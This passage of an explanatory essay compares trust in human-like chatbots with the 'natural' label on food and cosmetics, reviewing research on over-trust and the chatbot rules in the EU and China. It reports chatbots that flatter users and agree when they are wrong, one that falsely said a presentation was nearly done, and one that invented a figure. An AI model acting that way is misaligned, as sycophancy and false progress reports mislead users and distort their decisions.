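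If a user tests a chatbot and notices no mistakes, that is some evidence that the chatbot is good, but how much depends on what share of mistakes the user can spot. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, with 5% of its answers wrong, or poor, with 20% wrong. They ask ten questions and notice no mistakes. If they can spot every mistake, a good chatbot had a 60% chance of passing and a poor one had an 11% chance, so the user can be about 85% sure that the chatbot is good. But if they spot only one mistake in ten, a good chatbot had a 95% chance of passing and a poor one had an 82% chance, so the user should be only about 54% sure, up from 50% before the test.

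This could explain how a reasonable-looking test leads to over-trust, though the study did not establish that it did. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured how trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and a higher rating may have been more accurate. Even people who found a problem could reasonably trust the chatbot more if they had expected to find several. However, people who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems, so they may have learned the least from the exercise despite needing it most.

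Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because people treated the chatbot's answers as deliberate and reasoned, and partly because they relied on surface cues, particularly performance and usefulness. The University of Maryland's account also mentions a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations. None of these cues requires the chatbot to seem natural, and fast replies are not especially human-like.

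#### Carrying on despite errors

Some people notice a chatbot's errors and keep using it anyway. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed each of them at home or at work for about two hours. Most felt that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape their own lives, and this often mattered more to them than the AI's errors.

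Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce anything. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot. She felt it had helped her with much more important things, including recognising signs of spiritual abuse and escaping a religious cult.

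Beacock and colleagues argue that this behaviour is not simply over-trust. Many participants did not think the chatbots were reliable, and they weighed what they gained against the harm an error might do. A person can sensibly keep using an unreliable tool if it is useful enough, just as they might keep an old car that sometimes won't start.

People can rely on a chatbot too much without trusting it. Sal, a medical student, asked one for investment advice and did not realise until much later in the conversation that it had invented a key figure. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. But until he noticed the mistake, he was relying on a false number.

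Another participant, Lila, came closer to over-trust. She kept revising her work emails with ChatGPT because she believed anything it wrote was much better than what she could write. Beacock and colleagues found such deference more often in people who lacked confidence in their own judgment. That explanation concerns how people see themselves, so it would apply just as well to a chatbot with no human-like features.

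The researchers deliberately recruited people who used chatbots every day, so the study excluded anyone who had given up on them because of errors. The findings therefore can't show how often mistakes drive people away. Google's Jigsaw unit and another Google group funded the research, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot. Still, some participants experienced serious failures without changing their habits, so we can't assume that using chatbots will correct misplaced trust.

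### Safe but weak

People may think of natural products as safer but less potent than synthetic ones. Scott and colleagues point out that insulin, antibiotics and synthetic stain removers are widely accepted even though they are unnatural, which suggests that people give up naturalness when they need something strong. If people thought of human-like AI in the same way, they would see a warm chatbot as kind but not very capable. They might choose it to talk about a bad day at work, but use a plainer one to work out their taxes. They would not over-trust the warm chatbot's facts and, if anything, would trust them too little.

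Some evidence fits this pattern. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which people thought warmer chatbots were less risky but were no more willing to accept them. People were more willing to accept chatbots that sounded competent. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, those who found ChatGPT easy to use tended to see it as less risky. Students' overall trust had a correlation of 0.55 with how expert they thought ChatGPT was. Human-likeness did not significantly predict trust once the researchers accounted for expertise and five other qualities.

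The survey doesn't rule out an effect of human-likeness, because a human-like manner could make ChatGPT seem more expert, and the extra trust would then appear in the analysis as an effect of expertise. Yazan and colleagues also cite Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), who found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse, which does not fit the pattern. An outgoing manner may suggest confidence as well as kindness, and if so, "safe but weak" would be the wrong description of it.

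A chatbot that seems safe could also cause over-reliance, because people might stop checking its answers even if they don't think it especially clever. In *The Decision to Verify*, however, warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Participants earned only £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little reason to worry about errors. A similar experiment with more at stake might have a different result.

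The comparison also depends on what the user wants to know. A question about a drug interaction concerns safety, but it has a factual answer, and a gentle tone does not make "yes, that's fine" any more likely to be true. A worried user who mainly wants reassurance may not distinguish how comforting the answer sounds from whether it is correct.

### A manner that changes with the user

Everyone who buys a shampoo sees the same label. Companies can show different online advertisements to different customers, but the label doesn't change in response to what a customer thinks of it. A chatbot can pick up a user's slang, refer to their hobbies and agree with their opinions.

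Agreeing is the most worrying of these. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people asked a chatbot for advice about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more, thought its answers were better, and were less willing to repair the relationship with the other person than those whose chatbot was not sycophantic. People may not notice the flattery, because it confirms what they already believe.

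A chatbot can tell each user what that user wants to hear, whether or not it is true. A food label could do this only if it changed for each shopper, advertising low fat to one and high protein to another, whatever the packet contained. The food and cosmetics research therefore doesn't cover what may be the main way a chatbot can gain trust it doesn't deserve.

However, changing only a chatbot's manner may not do much. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, tailoring the explanations to each participant had no detectable effect on decisions. The sycophantic chatbots adapted their verdict as well as their manner, telling people they had been in the right. A chatbot could do that in a flat, robotic style, so the danger comes from adapting what it tells people, and naturalness may have little to do with it.

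### What regulators can check

#### Food and cosmetics

The US Food and Drug Administration has never formally defined "natural" for food. The FDA's *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling* describes its long-standing policy that a natural food should contain nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect to find in it. This includes any added colouring, whatever its source, so lemonade turned pink with beetroot juice would not count as natural.

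The FDA's policy on the word "natural" does not cover pesticides or explicitly address processing methods such as pasteurisation or irradiation. Leaving out processing is strange if the policy is meant to match what shoppers mean by the word, because people judge naturalness more by how a food is processed than by what it contains. The FDA also did not consider whether "natural" should describe any health benefit, so a food can satisfy the policy without being any healthier.

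Three petitions asked the FDA to define "natural", and a fourth asked it to ban the word from food labels. Some federal courts also asked whether the word could describe foods containing genetically engineered ingredients or high-fructose corn syrup. The FDA took public comments until May 2016 but has not issued a definition. Without one, consumers have brought class actions against companies such as Arizona Beverages and Nature Valley, as *100% All Natural Ambiguity* (2019) describes.

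Specific claims about cosmetics, such as "100% natural", are easy to check. In April 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced settlements with four companies over products sold online as "all natural" or "100% natural", and issued a complaint against a fifth. The FTC named the synthetic ingredients in each product. Beyond Coastal's "100% natural" sunscreen contained dimethicone, a silicone, and Rocky Mountain Sunscreen's "Natural Face Stick" contained polyethylene, a plastic.

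The FTC only had to show that the products contained synthetic ingredients, not that those ingredients were harmful, because "all natural" means that there are none. The settlements required the companies to have reliable evidence for any future claims about ingredients, the environment or health. Each violation of a final order could cost up to $16,000.

These cases were about whether the products were natural, not whether natural products are safer. If a company replaced the dimethicone with a plant oil that irritates the skin, its label would become true. So even in cosmetics, the law mostly regulates the claim that triggers the naturalness heuristic and leaves shoppers to decide whether a natural product is safer.

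Regulators can't disprove an advertisement for "natural conversation" by checking a list of ingredients. They could test whether listeners mistake the chatbot's voice for a human one, or whether users can interrupt it. But a good result would show only that the advertisement was accurate, and users could still infer too much from it. A claim that a chatbot is right 95% of the time is much easier to test, and more useful to users deciding whether to believe an answer.

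#### Human-like AI

Newer laws on human-like AI don't try to define "natural". They mainly require companies to tell users what they are dealing with. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify people when they are interacting with AI and to label AI-generated content. Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Chen (2026), in *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*. The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU has delayed penalties under its separate rules for high-risk AI, as Fadilpašić (2026) explains in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*

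Article 50, as adopted in 2024, requires no notice where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that they are dealing with AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about their medicines almost certainly knows this. The notice is more useful to someone who phones a company and hears a lifelike synthetic voice.

China's rules are more ambitious but cover fewer services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They apply to AI services, such as virtual companions, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

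The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the main duties in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies must make clear to users that they are not talking to a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, a pop-up must remind them that the content comes from AI. Companies must also remind users of the session's length after every two hours of continuous use.

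Some of the Chinese rules cover a chatbot's behaviour as well as its labelling. Companies may not cater excessively to users, encourage emotional dependency or use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. These rules address sycophancy much more directly than a notice does. They are also harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily see whether a pop-up appears but must judge when agreement becomes excessive. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

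The Chinese rules exclude services that do not involve ongoing emotional interaction, including customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions. This makes sense for a law about emotional dependence, but it leaves out many of the uses in which a wrong answer matters most. Like Article 50's duty to notify users, the rules do little about a friendly assistant that gets a fact wrong.

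### Whether telling users helps

Ibrahim and colleagues tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot. The plainest label, which identified the chatbot only as AI and not human, is the closest to Article 50's notice. The table shows how much each label changed people's belief that they were in the right and their willingness to make amends, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

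| Label | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| States that the chatbot is AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Warns that it may agree with users who are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Gives the same warning and describes the harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

A successful label would lower the first figure and raise the second. The researchers decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 would be too small to matter. For the plain label, the data are consistent with an improvement of at most about 0.15 on either measure, which is good evidence that it did not help much. The evidence is weaker for the warnings, which could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20, a small but worthwhile improvement.

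The plain label probably had so little effect because it told people something they already knew. People can know that a chatbot is AI and still accept a wrong answer from it. AI labels lower people's opinion of stories and emails, but that is not evidence that the labels help anyone spot a factual error.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why even explicit warnings had little influence. People may think about a warning when they rate a chatbot but still be swayed by feeling understood and cared for, which the labels did not significantly change. They may also accept that flattery affects other users but doubt that it affects them. Lastly, a warning may make people think they understand how the system works, a belief that other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice.

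The experiment was about personal advice, which can't be scored as right or wrong. Researchers should repeat it with factual questions and a chatbot that makes known errors. They should also count how often people reject correct answers, because a general warning could reduce over-reliance but also make people distrust answers that are right.

A warning about a human-like assistant can reduce over-reliance and still lower the user's score. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the user accepts 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, answers the remaining ten questions alone, getting half right, and scores 81. Suppose a warning makes the user reject a tenth of the answers they would have accepted, whether right or wrong. Over-reliance falls from 70% of wrong answers to 63%, but the user must answer 19 questions alone, and their average score falls to about 78. If the warning instead appeared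 only beside doubtful answers, and led the user to reject half of the wrong answers they would have accepted and none of the right ones, their score would rise to 84.5.

Specific warnings are harder to produce because they require a way to identify which of the system's answers are doubtful. Users can sometimes identify doubtful answers themselves by comparing sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, whereas those who searched the web did not. This is only a correlation, and people who asked a second AI may have been more skilled in other ways. Two AI systems can also make the same mistake.

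### A pleasant quality in place of evidence

The comparison with food and cosmetics still holds in one respect, because shoppers and chatbot users can both use something pleasant and easy to notice to guess at what they can't see. A shopper can't see whether a lotion is safe but may judge it by the word "natural", and a chatbot user often can't see whether an answer is true but may judge it by a friendly and professional tone. Neither the word nor the tone is precise enough to be much use as evidence. The user can judge an answer this way without ever thinking of the chatbot as natural.

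However, better information may be less effective for chatbots than for drugs. In the drug studies, most people stopped choosing the natural option when they learned that it was less safe. The University of Maryland's account suggests that people who have had a helpful, seamless experience with a chatbot are likely to trust their gut over an outside warning that the chatbot is biased. A regular user may have hundreds of helpful conversations to weigh against that warning, while a shopper who reads a warning about an unfamiliar lotion has only the label.
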